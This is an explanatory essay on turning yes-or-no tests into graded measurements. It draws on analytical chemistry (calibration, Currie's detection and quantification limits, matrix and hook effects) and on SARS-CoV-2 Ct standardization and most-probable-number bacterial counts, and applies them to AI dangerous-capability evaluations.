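# From detecting a dangerous capability to measuring how much of it an AI model has

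## Detecting a substance and measuring its amount

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or can help a person do it. Common subjects include biological weapons and attacks on computer networks. Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels at which they have said they will require stronger safeguards. The results depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget and training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance.

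Many of these tests report only whether a model shows the capability. Such a yes-or-no result can be correct every time and still not show how much of the capability the model has. Two models that both test positive may differ slightly or enormously, and a model family that tested positive last year may do so again this year after a big jump in capability or no change at all. Whether such results can be turned into a graded estimate, and what that would require, are questions about measurement. Analytical chemists, who identify and measure the substances in a sample, worked out much of the answer for their own tests decades ago.

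Chemists measure the amount of a substance by calibration. They run the test on standards, which are samples of known content, and plot the readings against the amounts. This plot, called a response curve, shows how the reading changes with the true amount. They then use the curve in reverse to convert an unknown sample's reading into an amount.

### Qualitative and quantitative analysis

The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), which standardises chemical terms, distinguishes identifying a substance from measuring its amount. *Nomenclature in Evaluation of Analytical Methods Including Detection and Quantification Capabilities* (Currie, 1995), written for IUPAC, defines qualitative analysis as identifying or classifying substances by properties such as melting point or spectrum. Quantitative analysis estimates an amount and gives it as a number with a unit. A chemist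 must identify a substance before measuring its amount, but can identify lead in old paint without measuring how much there is.

A qualitative result may be based on numerical measurements. Eurachem, a European network for analytical chemistry, describes qualitative analysis as analysis that returns a classification. A laboratory might work out where spilled oil came from, for example, or whether burnt debris contains an accelerant. The evidence for such a classification can include the frequencies and intensities of lines in a spectrum. A "positive" coronavirus test is likewise based on a count of amplification cycles. Such numbers do not show how much of a substance is present until someone has established how they relate to the amount.

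Drug regulators expect less evidence for a test that detects a substance than for one that measures its amount. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023) lists what a company normally demonstrates for each kind of test. For an identity test, the company shows only specificity, meaning that the test comes out positive with the substance and negative both without it and with close chemical relatives. For a limit test, which checks that an impurity stays below some level, the company adds a detection limit. It needs a calibration model and evidence of accuracy and precision only if it wants to state how much impurity there is. A laboratory can therefore have a fully validated identity test without ever having related its readings to an amount. An AI company's capability flag, when set against a threshold, serves the same purpose as a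 limit test.

### Building a calibration curve

Suppose a chemist wants to measure how much dye is in water, using an instrument that gives readings in arbitrary units. The chemist first prepares six standards and records a reading for each.

| Dye in the standard (mg per litre) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 4 | 12 | 23 | 32 | 44 | 53 |

The European Medicines Agency recommends at least five concentrations for checking a straight-line response, so six is one more than the minimum. The amounts in the standards have to be much more certain than the readings, because the usual fitting method treats the amounts as exact and attributes all the scatter to the instrument.

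Next comes the fit. Least squares, the method that picks the line with the smallest sum of squared misses, gives

reading = 3 + 5 × amount.

The 3 is the blank, the expected reading for water with no dye. The 5 is the sensitivity, the increase in the reading per milligram of dye. The six readings differ from the line by 1, −1, 0, −1, 1 and 0 units. The squares of these differences add up to 4. Dividing that sum by four (the number of standards minus the two fitted quantities) and taking the square root gives a scatter of 1 unit.

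The chemist then inverts the line:

amount = (reading − 3) / 5.

An unknown sample that reads 38 contains 7.0 mg per litre.

That figure needs an uncertainty, and Danzer and Currie (1998), in *Guidelines for Calibration in Analytical Chemistry*, give the formula. The interval around the estimate is

± t × (s / b) × √( 1/n + 1/m + (y − ȳ)² / (b² × Q) ).

Here s is the scatter (1), b is the slope (5), n is the number of readings of the unknown, and m is the number of standards (6). The reading of the unknown is y, and ȳ is the average reading of the standards (28). Q (70) is the sum of the squared distances of the standards' amounts from their average, and t is a multiplier, 2.78 for 95% confidence with six standards. For a single reading of 38, the interval is ±0.6 mg per litre. If four readings average 38, it narrows to ±0.4. More readings can't bring it below about ±0.3, because the line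 fitted to six standards is itself uncertain. The last term under the root widens the interval as the unknown moves away from the middle of the standards.

The misses also help to show whether a straight line was the right choice. Random misses suggest that the line is adequate, while a run of misses below the line followed by a run above it suggests a curve. Most people use the correlation coefficient for this check, but sources disagree slightly about it. The European Medicines Agency asks for either it or the closely related coefficient of determination. Danzer and Currie say that it has no meaning in calibration, since the chemist chose the amounts and they did not vary at random. Their argument is stronger, because spreading the standards further apart raises the coefficient without making the instrument any better.

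Danzer and Currie warn that empirical calibration curves of this kind generally do not stay valid over long periods or transfer from one laboratory to another. The curve also has to cover the whole procedure. Currie cautions that if the chemist calibrates only the instrument and leaves out the steps that prepare the sample, the calculated limits are likely to be much too small.

### Currie's three limits

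Noise makes readings near zero hard to interpret. Suppose many measurements of blanks have established that their readings average 3 with a scatter of 1, and a new sample reads 5. Does the sample contain dye, and if so, how much?

Until the late 1960s chemists answered such questions with inconsistent rules. Lloyd Currie, who worked at the US National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorted them out in a 1968 paper. NIST's essay on that paper, *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, describes his comparison of eight common definitions of the "detection limit". Currie applied all eight to the same measurement, a ten-minute count of a radioactive source with a detector that catches 10% of the decays, against a background of 20 counts a minute. The results differed by a factor of nearly 1,000. Some authors had used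 the term for the amount a test can detect and others for the amount it can measure.

Currie replaced the recipes with three limits, each tied to an error that the chemist agrees to tolerate.

The chemist sets the critical level, a cut-off for readings, so that a blank exceeds it by chance only 5% of the time. For bell-shaped noise, this level is 1.64 standard deviations above the average blank. In the dye example it is 4.64, so a reading of 5 counts as a detection.

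The detection limit is a property of the procedure, not of any single reading. If a sample contains just enough dye to bring its average reading to the cut-off of 4.64, half its readings will fall below the cut-off, and the chemist will miss the dye half the time. To reduce the misses to 5%, the sample must contain enough dye to raise the average by another 1.64 standard deviations, for a total of 3.29. Dividing by the slope of 5 gives a detection limit of about 0.66 mg per litre.

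The determination limit is the smallest amount that the chemist can measure with a stated precision, by convention a standard deviation of 10% of the amount. If the noise is constant, the signal must be ten times the noise, which corresponds to 2 mg of dye per litre. IUPAC now prefers "quantification limit" because chemists had used the older term for all three ideas.

| | Critical level | Detection limit | Determination limit |
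|---|---|---|---|
| Error that the chemist accepts | 5% false alarms | 5% misses | 10% relative standard deviation |
| Well-known blank | 1.64 standard deviations | 3.29 | 10 |
| Blank measured once beside each sample | 2.33 standard deviations | 4.65 | 14.1 |
| Counting with zero background | 0 counts | 2.71 counts | 100 counts |

The figures in the third row are larger by a factor of the square root of two, because subtracting one noisy reading from another adds the noise of both. The last row applies to radioactive decays and other things that arrive one by one. With no background, a single count proves that something is there, so the critical level is zero. Random counts scatter by the square root of their expected number, so 100 counts scatter by 10, or 10%. The 2.71 is an approximation of the exact figure, 3.00, which Currie gave in a later paper. A sample that yields 3 counts on average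 yields none about 5% of the time.

The table also shows how much more measurement requires than detection. With a well-known blank and constant noise, the chemist needs about three times as much substance to measure it as to detect it. If the sample holds no more than the detection limit, the chemist can average repeated readings instead, but noise falls only with the square root of their number, so a threefold improvement takes nine or ten readings. The gap is wider in the counting case, where going from 2.71 expected counts to 100 means counting about 37 times as long. Much of the gap comes from requiring a relative standard deviation of 10%. A single reading at the detection limit already has a relative standard deviation of about 30%, so it gives a rough estimate of the amount as well as showing that the substance is present.

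These ratios are the favourable case, since noise often grows with the amount. Currie works through an example in which the standard deviation rises by 0.04 for every unit of signal. The detection limit rises only from 3.29 to 3.52 blank standard deviations, while the determination limit rises from 10 to 16.67. If the standard deviation rises by 0.10 per unit, no amount is large enough for a single reading to be good to 10%, so there is no determination limit, although the test would still reliably detect large amounts. Repeating the measurement reduces random error but not systematic error.

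Two mistakes are common. The first is using three standard deviations as both the cut-off for readings and the detection limit. Currie points out that this rule almost never raises a false alarm but misses half of the samples exactly at the supposed limit. The second is treating "not detected" as "absent". The dye test will usually miss 0.2 mg per litre, so a negative result is little evidence against an amount that small. Currie recommends reporting the estimate and its uncertainty even when the reading falls below the critical level, and never replacing the estimate with zero.

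IUPAC and the International Organization for Standardization adopted a common position on these limits in the 1990s. In *Detection and Quantification Capabilities and the Evaluation of Low-Level Data*, Currie (1999) still listed the behaviour of blanks, non-linear models and hidden data processing among the unsolved problems.

### A flag has a response curve too

The critical level reduces a reading to a yes or a no and discards the rest of the information in it. A chemist can recover some of that information by repeating the test. Liteanu and Rica, in *On the Detection Limit*, measured seven steel standards with known chromium contents 31 times each on a spectrometer. They set a cut-off at 18 instrument units, counted every reading above it as a detection, and recorded the share of detections for each standard.

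| Chromium in the steel (%) | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.043 | 0.064 | 0.074 | 0.102 | 0.130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of readings above the cut-off | 3% | 3% | 16% | 29% | 45% | 84% | 94% |

The share of yes answers rises with the chromium, so it can itself be used as a measurement. Liteanu and Rica fitted a curve to it and obtained a detection limit of 0.139% chromium, close to the 0.128% they got from the full readings. The curve can also be used to estimate the chromium in an unknown steel. If the steel gave a yes 45% of the time in 31 tries, the estimate would be about 0.074%, and one standard error either way in the share would correspond to roughly 0.067% to 0.081%.

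This is the most direct laboratory evidence that a yes/no test can be used to estimate an amount, but it required strict conditions. The chemists had standards and tested each one many times, with independent noise each time. The amounts were also in the range where the test sometimes gives a yes and sometimes a no. Steels with 1% and 5% chromium would both give a yes every time, so repeating the test would not tell them apart.

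### Working range

Every test has a working range, outside which its readings can't be reliably converted into amounts. Noise obscures the signal below that range, and above it the response usually flattens as the detector, or the chemical reaction behind it, reaches capacity. The uncertainty in an amount is roughly the scatter of the readings divided by the slope of the curve of reading against amount, so it grows without limit as the slope approaches zero, even if the readings remain highly repeatable.

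According to the European Medicines Agency, immunoassays, which detect a substance with antibodies, and tests on living cells usually produce S-shaped curves when the concentrations cover a wide enough range. Such a curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. A chemist can calibrate it by fitting a logistic function with four or five parameters, so the curvature alone does not prevent measurement.

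Extrapolation is riskier. In the dye example, a reading of 90 would correspond to 17.4 mg per litre on the fitted line, but no standard went above 10 mg per litre, so the data don't show whether the line stays straight beyond that. The chemist would dilute the sample, read it again within the range of the standards, and multiply the result by the dilution factor.

### Matrix effects, standard addition and recovery

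In chemistry, the matrix is everything in a sample other than the substance being measured. It can raise or lower the reading even when the amount of the substance stays the same. When that happens, a calibration curve built from clean standards gives wrong results with narrow error bars.

Suppose the dye is now in river water, and something in the river suppresses the signal. After subtracting the blank, the chemist gets a reading of 20. Dividing by the clean-water slope of 5 gives 4 mg per litre. To check, the chemist adds a known 4 mg per litre of dye to the same river water, and the reading rises to 30. Adding another 4 mg per litre raises it to 40. In this water, each added milligram per litre raises the reading by only 2.5 units, so the original reading of 20 means 8 mg per litre, twice the first answer.

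This procedure, called standard addition, in effect builds the calibration curve inside the sample itself. The chemist must be able to remove the blank, must add the substance in the same chemical form as in the sample, and must assume that the line stays straight down to zero, where there are no data points. Danzer and Currie call the method unsafe when nobody has verified the last assumption, but say there is hardly an alternative when a matrix effect seems likely.

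The same additions also give the recovery, which is the share of a known added amount that the analysis measures. The chemist added 4 mg per litre, but the result read from the clean-water curve rose by only 2 mg per litre, a recovery of 50%. The European Medicines Agency expects companies to report accuracy as a recovery or as the difference from the accepted true value, for instance from three concentrations with three repeats each. A poor recovery reveals a fault that repeated measurements of the original sample would miss, because every reading would be suppressed in the same way.

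Elicitation raises a similar difficulty for AI tests. Weak prompting or missing tools can lower a model's score while the capability stays the same.

### When a larger amount gives a smaller reading

The curves so far have risen or gone flat, but some rise and then fall. The best-known case is the high-dose hook effect in sandwich immunoassays, a common type of blood test. The test uses two antibodies that bind to different parts of the same target molecule. One captures the target, and the other carries a label that produces the signal. A target molecule held by both forms a "sandwich", and at first more target means more sandwiches. But according to *Spurious Serum Hormone Immunoassay Results*, far too much target can saturate both antibodies separately. Each antibody then holds its own target molecule, so few sandwiches form and the signal drops.

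*Upfront dilution of ferritin samples to reduce hook effect* (Wu and Hayden, 2017) reports two cases of falsely low readings at a New York hospital. Ferritin is a protein that stores iron, and the laboratory's usual range for men was 22 to 322 micrograms per litre. For two samples that contained 86,028 and 126,050, the analyser reported 1,495 and 1,020, in the order the paper lists them, so the larger amount gave the smaller reading. Both readings were below the analyser's upper limit of 1,650, so nothing marked them as suspect. The laboratory retested the samples because the clinicians were worried.

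Diluting a sample reveals whether its reading was falsely low. When Wu and Hayden had the analyser dilute each sample fivefold before reading it, both results were above the measurable range, so the samples were diluted further until the true figures could be read. On the rising part of a curve, the diluted sample's reading multiplied by the dilution factor should match the original reading. If it is far higher, the original sample was past the point where the curve turns down.

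The concentration above which a test's signal starts to fall (the hook effect) can depend on the fluid being tested. In *Multiplex lateral flow assay development for snake venom detection in biological matrices*, a strip test for the venom of *Bothrops* snakes lost signal above 10,000 nanograms per millilitre in urine and some kinds of plasma, but only above 100,000 in serum.

### If nobody knows the curve

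Without noise, the reading is f(c), where c is the true amount and f is the response curve. What an analyst can infer from a set of readings depends on what they know about f.

If the analyst knows only that f rises, the readings can only rank the samples by amount. Stretching the scale of amounts in some places and squeezing it in others, while preserving the order, turns any rising curve that fits the readings into a different one that fits them equally well. More samples and repeats do not help, because every new reading fits both curves too. Metrologists, who study measurement, use the term "ordinal quantity" for a property whose values have an order but no meaningful distances between them. In his talk at the workshop that *Assessment of Performance and Uncertainty in Qualitative Chemical Analysis* describes, Gunnar Nordin placed ordinal quantities in the middle of three categories,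 between ordinary quantities and nominal properties, which are only labels.

Knowing the shape of f lets us compare differences between amounts. If f is a straight line with unknown slope and intercept, equal gaps between readings mean equal gaps between amounts, but the size of those gaps in milligrams is unknown. With a reliable blank, a sample containing none of the substance, we can also compare ratios and say, for example, that one sample contains three times as much as another. Standards, which contain known amounts, let us express the results in milligrams. They are useful even when the shape of f is unknown. If f always increases and a sample's reading falls between those of the 4 mg and 6 mg standards, the sample contains between 4 and 6 mg.

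If f does not always rise, readings do not even reliably rank samples by amount. A ferritin reading of 1,020 micrograms per litre can come from a patient with that concentration or from one with more than a hundred times as much. Currie likewise names a curve that both rises and falls as the case in which converting a signal into an amount fails.

The amount inferred from a test score depends heavily on the assumed shape of the relationship between the two. For example, three samples, or three AI models, might score 20, 40 and 60 on a test. One analyst believes that score = 10c, where c is the amount of the substance or capability, while another believes that score = c².

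| Score | Amount if score = 10c | Amount if score = c² |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 40 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 60 | 6.0 | 7.7 |

Both analysts rank the three in the same order. The first finds equal steps of 2 between them, and three times as much in the top scorer as in the bottom one. The second finds steps of about 1.9 and 1.4, and only 1.7 times as much in the top scorer. If the same scores came from three successive years, the first analyst would report steady growth and the second a slowdown.

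The analysts can also disagree about safety. Suppose stronger safeguards become necessary at an amount of 7. On the first curve, all three fall short of that threshold, but on the second, the top scorer is already past it. A single standard, meaning a sample known to contain exactly 7, would settle the dispute if someone could obtain one and run it through the same test. If the first curve is right, the standard would score 70, and the top scorer's 60 would put it below the threshold. If the second is right, the standard would score 49, and the top scorer would be above the threshold. The analysts need to know only that the curve rises to make this comparison, but it wouldn't show how far past the threshold the top scorer is.

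## Coronavirus tests read as measures of viral load

The standard laboratory test for the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2 gives a yes-or-no result for whether it detected the virus's genetic material in a sample. Most machines that run the test also produce a number in the process. During the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors and health officials began to treat this number as a measure of viral load, the amount of virus in a sample. Some guidelines used it to help decide when patients could leave isolation. Several research groups then sent identical samples to many laboratories and compared the resulting numbers.

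### The cycle threshold

The test uses the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material. The coronavirus carries its genes as RNA, so an enzyme first copies them into DNA. A machine then repeatedly heats and cools the mixture, and in each cycle a second enzyme roughly doubles the amount of target DNA. A fluorescent probe glows more brightly as the copies accumulate. The cycle threshold, or Ct, is the number of cycles the glow takes to rise above a fixed level. If the glow never reaches that level, the test is negative.

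A sample with more virus starts with more copies and needs fewer doublings, so a lower Ct means more virus. If the reaction starts with N copies and the machine needs T copies to register a signal, then

N × 2^Ct = T, and so Ct = log₂(T) − log₂(N).

Ten times as much virus lowers the Ct by log₂(10), or 3.32 cycles. A plot of Ct against the logarithm of the amount is therefore a straight line, and its theoretical slope is known before any standards are run.

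Theory does not predict the height of the line, which depends on the brightness of the probe, the threshold the manufacturer chose, the share of the swab fluid that goes into the reaction, and how much RNA survives extraction. Some machines also leave the first few cycles out of the count. Two assays can therefore give very different Ct values for the same sample even when both are working properly.

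Because the scale is logarithmic, modest gaps in Ct correspond to large differences in amount.

| Difference in Ct | 1 | 3.32 | 5 | 10 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of amounts, with perfect doubling | 2 | 10 | 32 | 1,024 | 16,384 |

If one assay gives a Ct of 25 and another gives 30 for the same sample, a doctor who compares them directly will think the second result means 32 times less virus. This problem largely disappears within a single assay, because T is the same for every sample and cancels when a laboratory subtracts one Ct from another. The laboratory can then say that one sample holds about ten times as much viral RNA as another without knowing the amount in either.

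### Why US tests gave only a yes or a no

The FDA, the US regulator of medical tests, authorised Roche's cobas test for emergency use in March 2020, for "qualitative detection" of the virus. Eight months later, every commercial test on the US market was still qualitative, according to *Ct Values* (2020), a guide from the Association of Public Health Laboratories.

One reason was that a measurement needs more evidence. AACC (2021), a professional body for clinical chemists, pointed out that a quantitative test needs a determination limit as well as a detection limit. Establishing a determination limit takes several calibrators of known content, and certified reference materials for the coronavirus had only recently appeared. Another reason was testing capacity. *Important issues to consider before interpreting and applying Ct values*, from the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP), credits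 yes-or-no reporting with helping US laboratories go from a few thousand tests a day to millions. AMP feared a bottleneck if doctors began to ask only for the tests that produce a Ct.

Doctors already used quantitative PCR to monitor HIV. APHL explains that the HIV test uses blood, a uniform fluid that staff can collect in a standard way. The test also includes known dilutions of virus, which give the laboratory a calibration curve for converting each patient's Ct into an amount of virus. The coronavirus tests had no such dilutions, and nasal swabs are far less uniform than blood samples.

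Some states asked laboratories to report Ct values anyway. In response, the American Clinical Laboratory Association, a trade group, wrote to health commissioners in January 2021 to warn of "potentially inappropriate use" (ACLA, 2021). APHL had already told laboratories that printing a Ct value on a patient's report would break the rules for a qualitative test, but it left some room for non-routine use of the values in outbreak investigations.

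AMP and the Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) issued a joint statement in March 2021 that advised against routine use of Ct values in clinical decisions. AMP cites a study in which Ct correlated with deaths in hospital on two different tests. But the Ct levels that marked high risk differed between the tests, and the middle halves of the patient groups overlapped by 20% to 50%, so a Ct value could still be a poor guide to an individual patient's risk.

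AACC also discouraged laboratories from reporting Ct values to guide care, and listed nearly 30 factors that can alter a Ct or its interpretation. It acknowledged that some laboratories were under pressure from their own doctors to report them, and suggested that those laboratories report low, medium or high, or give the Ct as a difference from a calibrator. Giving the difference is better because it removes any offset in the assay, while categories based on raw Ct values keep the offset and hide it.

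### Identical samples, different readings

Austria's quality-assurance scheme provided early evidence of how large the offsets were. In *Variability of cycle threshold values in an external quality assessment scheme*, Buchta, Görzer and colleagues analysed results from 66 laboratories that ran 101 test systems on the same five samples. Two samples contained no virus, one was clearly positive, one was close to the detection limit, and one had a Ct near 30, the value that some discharge guidelines used.

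The tests worked well as detectors. The laboratories reported only two false positives, and 91 of the 101 systems found the virus in all three positive samples. The other ten missed only the weakest sample.

The Ct values were much less consistent. For the sample near 30, they averaged 29.2 but ranged from 18.0 to 42.5. With perfect doubling, those extremes would correspond to a more than 20-million-fold difference in viral load. The standard deviation was 3.6 cycles, or about twelvefold. A discharge rule set at a Ct of 30 would still have led to different decisions for the same sample, depending on which laboratory tested it.

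Across all the samples, 36 of the 466 reported values lay more than four cycles from the average for the same sample and gene, and the farthest was 18 cycles away. Nine protocols produced 30 of those 36 values. Buchta and colleagues concluded that the large deviations were systematic errors, which a laboratory can correct once it has a standard.

In later rounds of testing, laboratories also agreed well on whether the virus was present but not on Ct. Fan, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the comparability of cycle threshold values*, collected 1,401 reports on samples of the omicron variant. The laboratories were right about whether the virus was present 99.73% of the time, yet their Ct values varied significantly.

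The Austrian comparison could not show how much virus a given Ct stood for, because nobody had counted the copies in the samples. In Ireland, 16 laboratories tested a panel whose contents the organisers had measured by digital PCR. This method splits a sample into many tiny portions and counts how many contain the target, so it needs no calibration curve. The five positive samples held about 200 to 200,000 copies per millilitre. The laboratories learned these figures only after submitting their results.

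In *Comparison and correlation of commercial SARS-CoV-2 real-time-PCR assays*, Carroll and McNamara (2021) fitted a line relating cycle threshold (Ct) to viral concentration for each assay. The slopes agreed with the theoretical 3.3 cycles per tenfold change in concentration, but the lines sat at different heights. At 1,000 copies per millilitre, the average Ct was 31 on one assay and 37.5 on another. A Ct of 34 meant about 150 copies per millilitre on one assay and more than 7,000 on another. Irish guidelines at the time equated a Ct of 34 with fewer than 100 copies per millilitre.

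Only one to six laboratories used each Irish assay, so the individual lines are rough, but a much larger German scheme found the same pattern. Its organisers sent 305 laboratories two reference materials, one with about 10 million copies per millilitre and the other with about 1 million (Vierbaum, Wojtalewicz and colleagues, 2022, *RNA reference materials with defined viral RNA loads of SARS-CoV-2*). They chose this range because laboratories can seldom grow virus from samples that contain less. The laboratories returned 1,109 pairs of readings.

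Readings pooled across laboratories could not reliably distinguish the two materials. For the viral gene that most laboratories targeted, about 95% of readings fell between 17.5 and 27.0 on the stronger material and between 20.6 and 30.2 on the weaker one, so a reading of 24 could have come from either. But nearly every laboratory could tell the two apart on its own equipment. The median gap between the two was 3.1 to 3.4 cycles on every widely used assay, compared with a theoretical 3.32.

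The German laboratories therefore shared a slope but had different offsets, and a single reference material is enough to determine an offset. If a laboratory gets a Ct of 27 on the material with a million copies per millilitre and 30.3 on a patient's sample, the sample has a tenth as many copies, or about 100,000 per millilitre. A laboratory that gets 22 on the same material should get about 25.3 on the patient's sample and reach the same answer. Vierbaum and colleagues concluded that no universal Ct can represent a given viral load, and that each laboratory has to find its own value for every assay and target gene. They also recommended running such materials as regular controls, because readings can shift between runs on the same instrument.

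A study at three US sites suggests that a laboratory cannot work out its offset from the assay's design and so still needs the reference material. Gavina, Franco and colleagues (2023), in *Standardization of SARS-CoV-2 Cycle Threshold Values*, prepared seven tenfold dilutions of cultured virus in pooled swab fluid from patients without the virus, and tested them on several commercial platforms. The spread in readings at a single dilution ranged from 3.4 to 6.0 cycles. The study found no relation between the differences among assays and their target gene, sample volume or measured efficiency. For one kit that all three sites ran, results differed between sites by only about one cycle or less on average.

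The US sites also found slopes that differed from theory. At 100% efficiency, the target doubles in every cycle. Most assays were close to that, but the cobas test gave efficiencies of 113% to 137%. PCR cannot more than double its target in a cycle, so something besides the doubling must have affected those readings.

### What calibration removed

Kirby, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Institutional Study Benchmarking Cycle Threshold Values*, measured how much assays disagreed before and after calibration. The calibration standard was a harmless virus carrying the coronavirus genome, whose copies two national measurement laboratories had counted by digital PCR. One older Abbott machine does not count its first cycles, so its Ct readings were far from the others. Among the remaining assays, Ct readings at a given viral load varied over a range of ten cycles, so the same Ct could mean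 viral loads a thousandfold apart.

The participating laboratories then used the standard to draw a calibration curve for each assay and tested dilutions of patients' specimens. Once they had converted the readings into copies per millilitre, the highest and lowest estimates for a specimen differed by a factor of about 13 on average. The standard deviation was about 2.3-fold. Excluding three assays that agreed less well reduced the range to about 4.5-fold. Laboratories generally accept a threefold difference between viral load tests, so even this range was slightly too wide, though it was far narrower than a thousandfold.

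Assays worldwide need a common standard for their results to agree. WHO (2020) reports a multi-centre study of two candidate materials, which led to the first WHO International Standard for SARS-CoV-2 RNA. The standard defines its own unit, the international unit (IU), so laboratories can agree on an amount without first settling how many copies of the genome it represents. NIBSC, the British institute that supplies the standard, instructs users to dilute it in a fluid suited to the assay to limit matrix effects.

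Voermans, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *Standardization of SARS-CoV-2 Nucleic Acid Amplification Techniques by Calibration and Quantification*, used the WHO standard to compare two tests at a hospital in Rotterdam that did not even produce the same kind of number. One was the cobas test. The other, Hologic's Panther test, copies RNA continuously instead of in cycles, so it has no Ct. It does record how many minutes the signal takes to reach a threshold. The researchers ran tenfold dilutions of the standard on both machines and fitted two lines:

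Ct = 43.5 − 2.85 × log₁₀(IU per ml)

minutes = 24.9 − 2.08 × log₁₀(IU per ml).

These lines convert both cycles and minutes into international units. A Ct of 32, for example, is about 10,000 IU per millilitre. The hospital had required a Ct above 32 as one condition for lifting isolation. It replaced this with a viral load below 10,000 IU per millilitre, which staff could apply to results from either machine.

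On average, the two calibrated tests differed by only 0.08 on the log₁₀ scale, or about 1.2-fold. Individual samples agreed much less well. The limits of agreement, which should contain about 95% of the differences, were +1.50 and −1.34, so one test could read up to 32 times higher than the other or 22 times lower. A five-cycle offset also produces a 32-fold gap. Some of this scatter may come from the extra round of freezing and thawing that the samples went through before the Panther test. But a patient near the hospital's new cut-off could still be above it on one machine and below it on the other.

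The largest disagreement, almost a thousandfold, came from a very weak sample that took 26.5 minutes on the Panther machine. The fitted line converts that time to less than 1 IU per millilitre. The weakest standard contained 1 IU, and the test's detection limit was about 92, so the researchers were extrapolating well outside the working range.

### What calibration left in place

A standard calibrates only the laboratory's part of the test, which begins after the patient has been swabbed. If the swab picks up half as much material as it should, a perfectly calibrated test will report half the viral load. APHL notes that the amount collected varies with the skill of the person swabbing, which nostril they swab first, and whether the patient has recently eaten or drunk. Many of the tests had no control to show whether a swab had collected enough material. Voermans and colleagues urged caution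 about their own calibrated results for this reason. Currie's warning about calibrating only the instrument applies here too, although nobody can put a known amount of virus in a patient's nose to check how much the swab recovers.

Viral load also differs from what doctors often wanted to know, which was whether the patient could infect someone else. PCR detects fragments of RNA that linger after the infectious virus has gone, sometimes for weeks. APHL thought a low Ct soon after infection was reasonable evidence of a high chance of transmission, but it knew of no viral load below which a patient could not infect others. Finding that threshold would take data on infection itself, which better calibration of the RNA reading would not provide.

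Calibrated tests eventually reached the US market. In June 2022 the FDA authorised a new version of Roche's test, the cobas SARS-CoV-2 Duo, which according to Roche (2022) gives a viral load traceable to the WHO standard. However, LabMedica's *PCR Test Simultaneously Detects COVID-19 and Quantitatively Measures Viral Load Levels* reports that only the test's yes-or-no result was meant for diagnosis.

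### Converting a Ct without a full standard curve

Some researchers think laboratories gave up too easily on the Ct values they already had. Scientists understand PCR well enough to predict most of the calibration curve, and Hill, Yilmaz and colleagues (2024), in *ct2vl*, used this knowledge to build free software that converts Ct values into viral loads. They accept that raw values are misleading, since a Ct of 26 meant 100 copies per millilitre on one Abbott machine and nearly 500,000 on another. But they argue that a laboratory can correct for this without preparing standards across the whole range of viral loads, which spans at least a billionfold in patients.

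The software needs two things. One is an anchor point, a single viral load for which the laboratory knows the Ct. Laboratories usually have one already, because they measure the detection limit before they start using a test. The other is a set of recordings that show how the glow grew, cycle by cycle, in positive samples. From these the software estimates how much the target multiplies in each cycle. If that growth factor, g, were constant, the conversion would be

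viral load = anchor load × g^(anchor Ct − Ct).

On the machine that Hill and colleagues studied, the anchor was 100 copies per millilitre at a Ct of 37.83. For a sample with a Ct of 25.32, perfect doubling would give about 583,000 copies per millilitre. The software gives about 299,000, roughly half as many, because the recorded growth over that stretch was roughly 1.9-fold per cycle, and the small shortfall from doubling compounds over a dozen cycles.

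Hill and colleagues checked the software against reference material of known content and found a median error of 1.6-fold across five orders of magnitude. The error grew only slightly when they replaced the anchor Ct with each of 23 separate measurements of it. This is good evidence that knowledge of the mechanism can replace most of a standard curve. However, they tested only one type of machine and used manufactured particles in clean transport fluid, so the result does not show how well the method works on patients' swabs.

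The conversion still depends on a standard, because it needs a known viral load at the anchor point. If that figure is double the true value, every converted result will be doubled too. The method also assumes that new samples amplify like the ones in the recordings. The software allows growth to slow in later cycles, but it converts each new sample from its Ct alone. If a patient has just drunk something that inhibits PCR, or if some of the RNA is lost in extraction, the Ct rises and the software reports less virus than the swab contained.

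A laboratory also cannot safely skip the recordings and assume perfect doubling. On the line that Voermans and colleagues fitted for the cobas test, a 10,000-fold difference in virus changes the Ct by 11.4 cycles. Perfect doubling over 11.4 cycles would give only about a 2,700-fold difference.

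## Counting bacteria with yes/no tests on diluted samples

Converting a Ct into a viral load required at least one sample of known content. Microbiologists who test food and water can often estimate the number of bacteria without one, even though their test gives only a yes or a no. They put some of the sample in a tube of nutrient broth, incubate it and look for growth. FSIS's *MLG Appendix 2* (2021), a guide from the US Department of Agriculture, lists gas and visible cloudiness as possible signs. A tube that received one living organism can end up as cloudy as one that received a thousand. But by repeating the test on smaller and smaller portions, a laboratory can estimate how many organisms a gram of the sample contains, a figure called the most probable number (MPN).

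The usual alternative is to spread the sample on a solid medium and count the colonies. Halvorson and Ziegler, in *Application of Statistics to Problems in Bacteriology* (1933), describe how this failed when they tried to count the bacteria in the pickle used to cure meat. They saw 500,000 to a million per millilitre under the microscope, but their plates gave 10,000 or fewer, and they concluded that many of the bacteria could not develop on solid media. The microscope counts were also unreliable, because the salt spoiled the stain and hid many of the organisms, so they used tubes of broth instead.

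### What a clear tube implies

Bacteriologists had long diluted samples in steps of ten and tested one tube at each step. If bacteria grew in 1 ml of a 1:100 dilution but not in 1 ml of a 1:1,000 dilution, they estimated that the original sample held between 100 and 1,000 organisms per millilitre. In 1908 Phelps introduced a rule that based the estimate on the highest dilution that showed growth, which here gives 100 per millilitre, and a committee of the American Public Health Association adopted it.

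Halvorson and Ziegler objected that a much weaker or stronger sample can give the same pair of results by chance. A sample with 50 organisms per millilitre gives that pair 37% of the time, and one with 2,000 gives it 14% of the time.

McCrady (1915), in *The Numerical Interpretation of Fermentation-Tube Results*, showed how to take chance into account. Suppose 100 ml of water contains a single bacterium. If a microbiologist draws 1 ml, the probability of missing the bacterium is 0.99. With two bacteria, the probability of missing both is 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, and with x bacteria it is 0.99 to the power x. Other statisticians soon put this in a more general form. If a sample has c organisms per millilitre and a tube receives v millilitres, then

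probability that the tube stays clear = exp(−cv).

The product cv is the average number of organisms in such a tube. When it is 1, about 37% of tubes stay clear.

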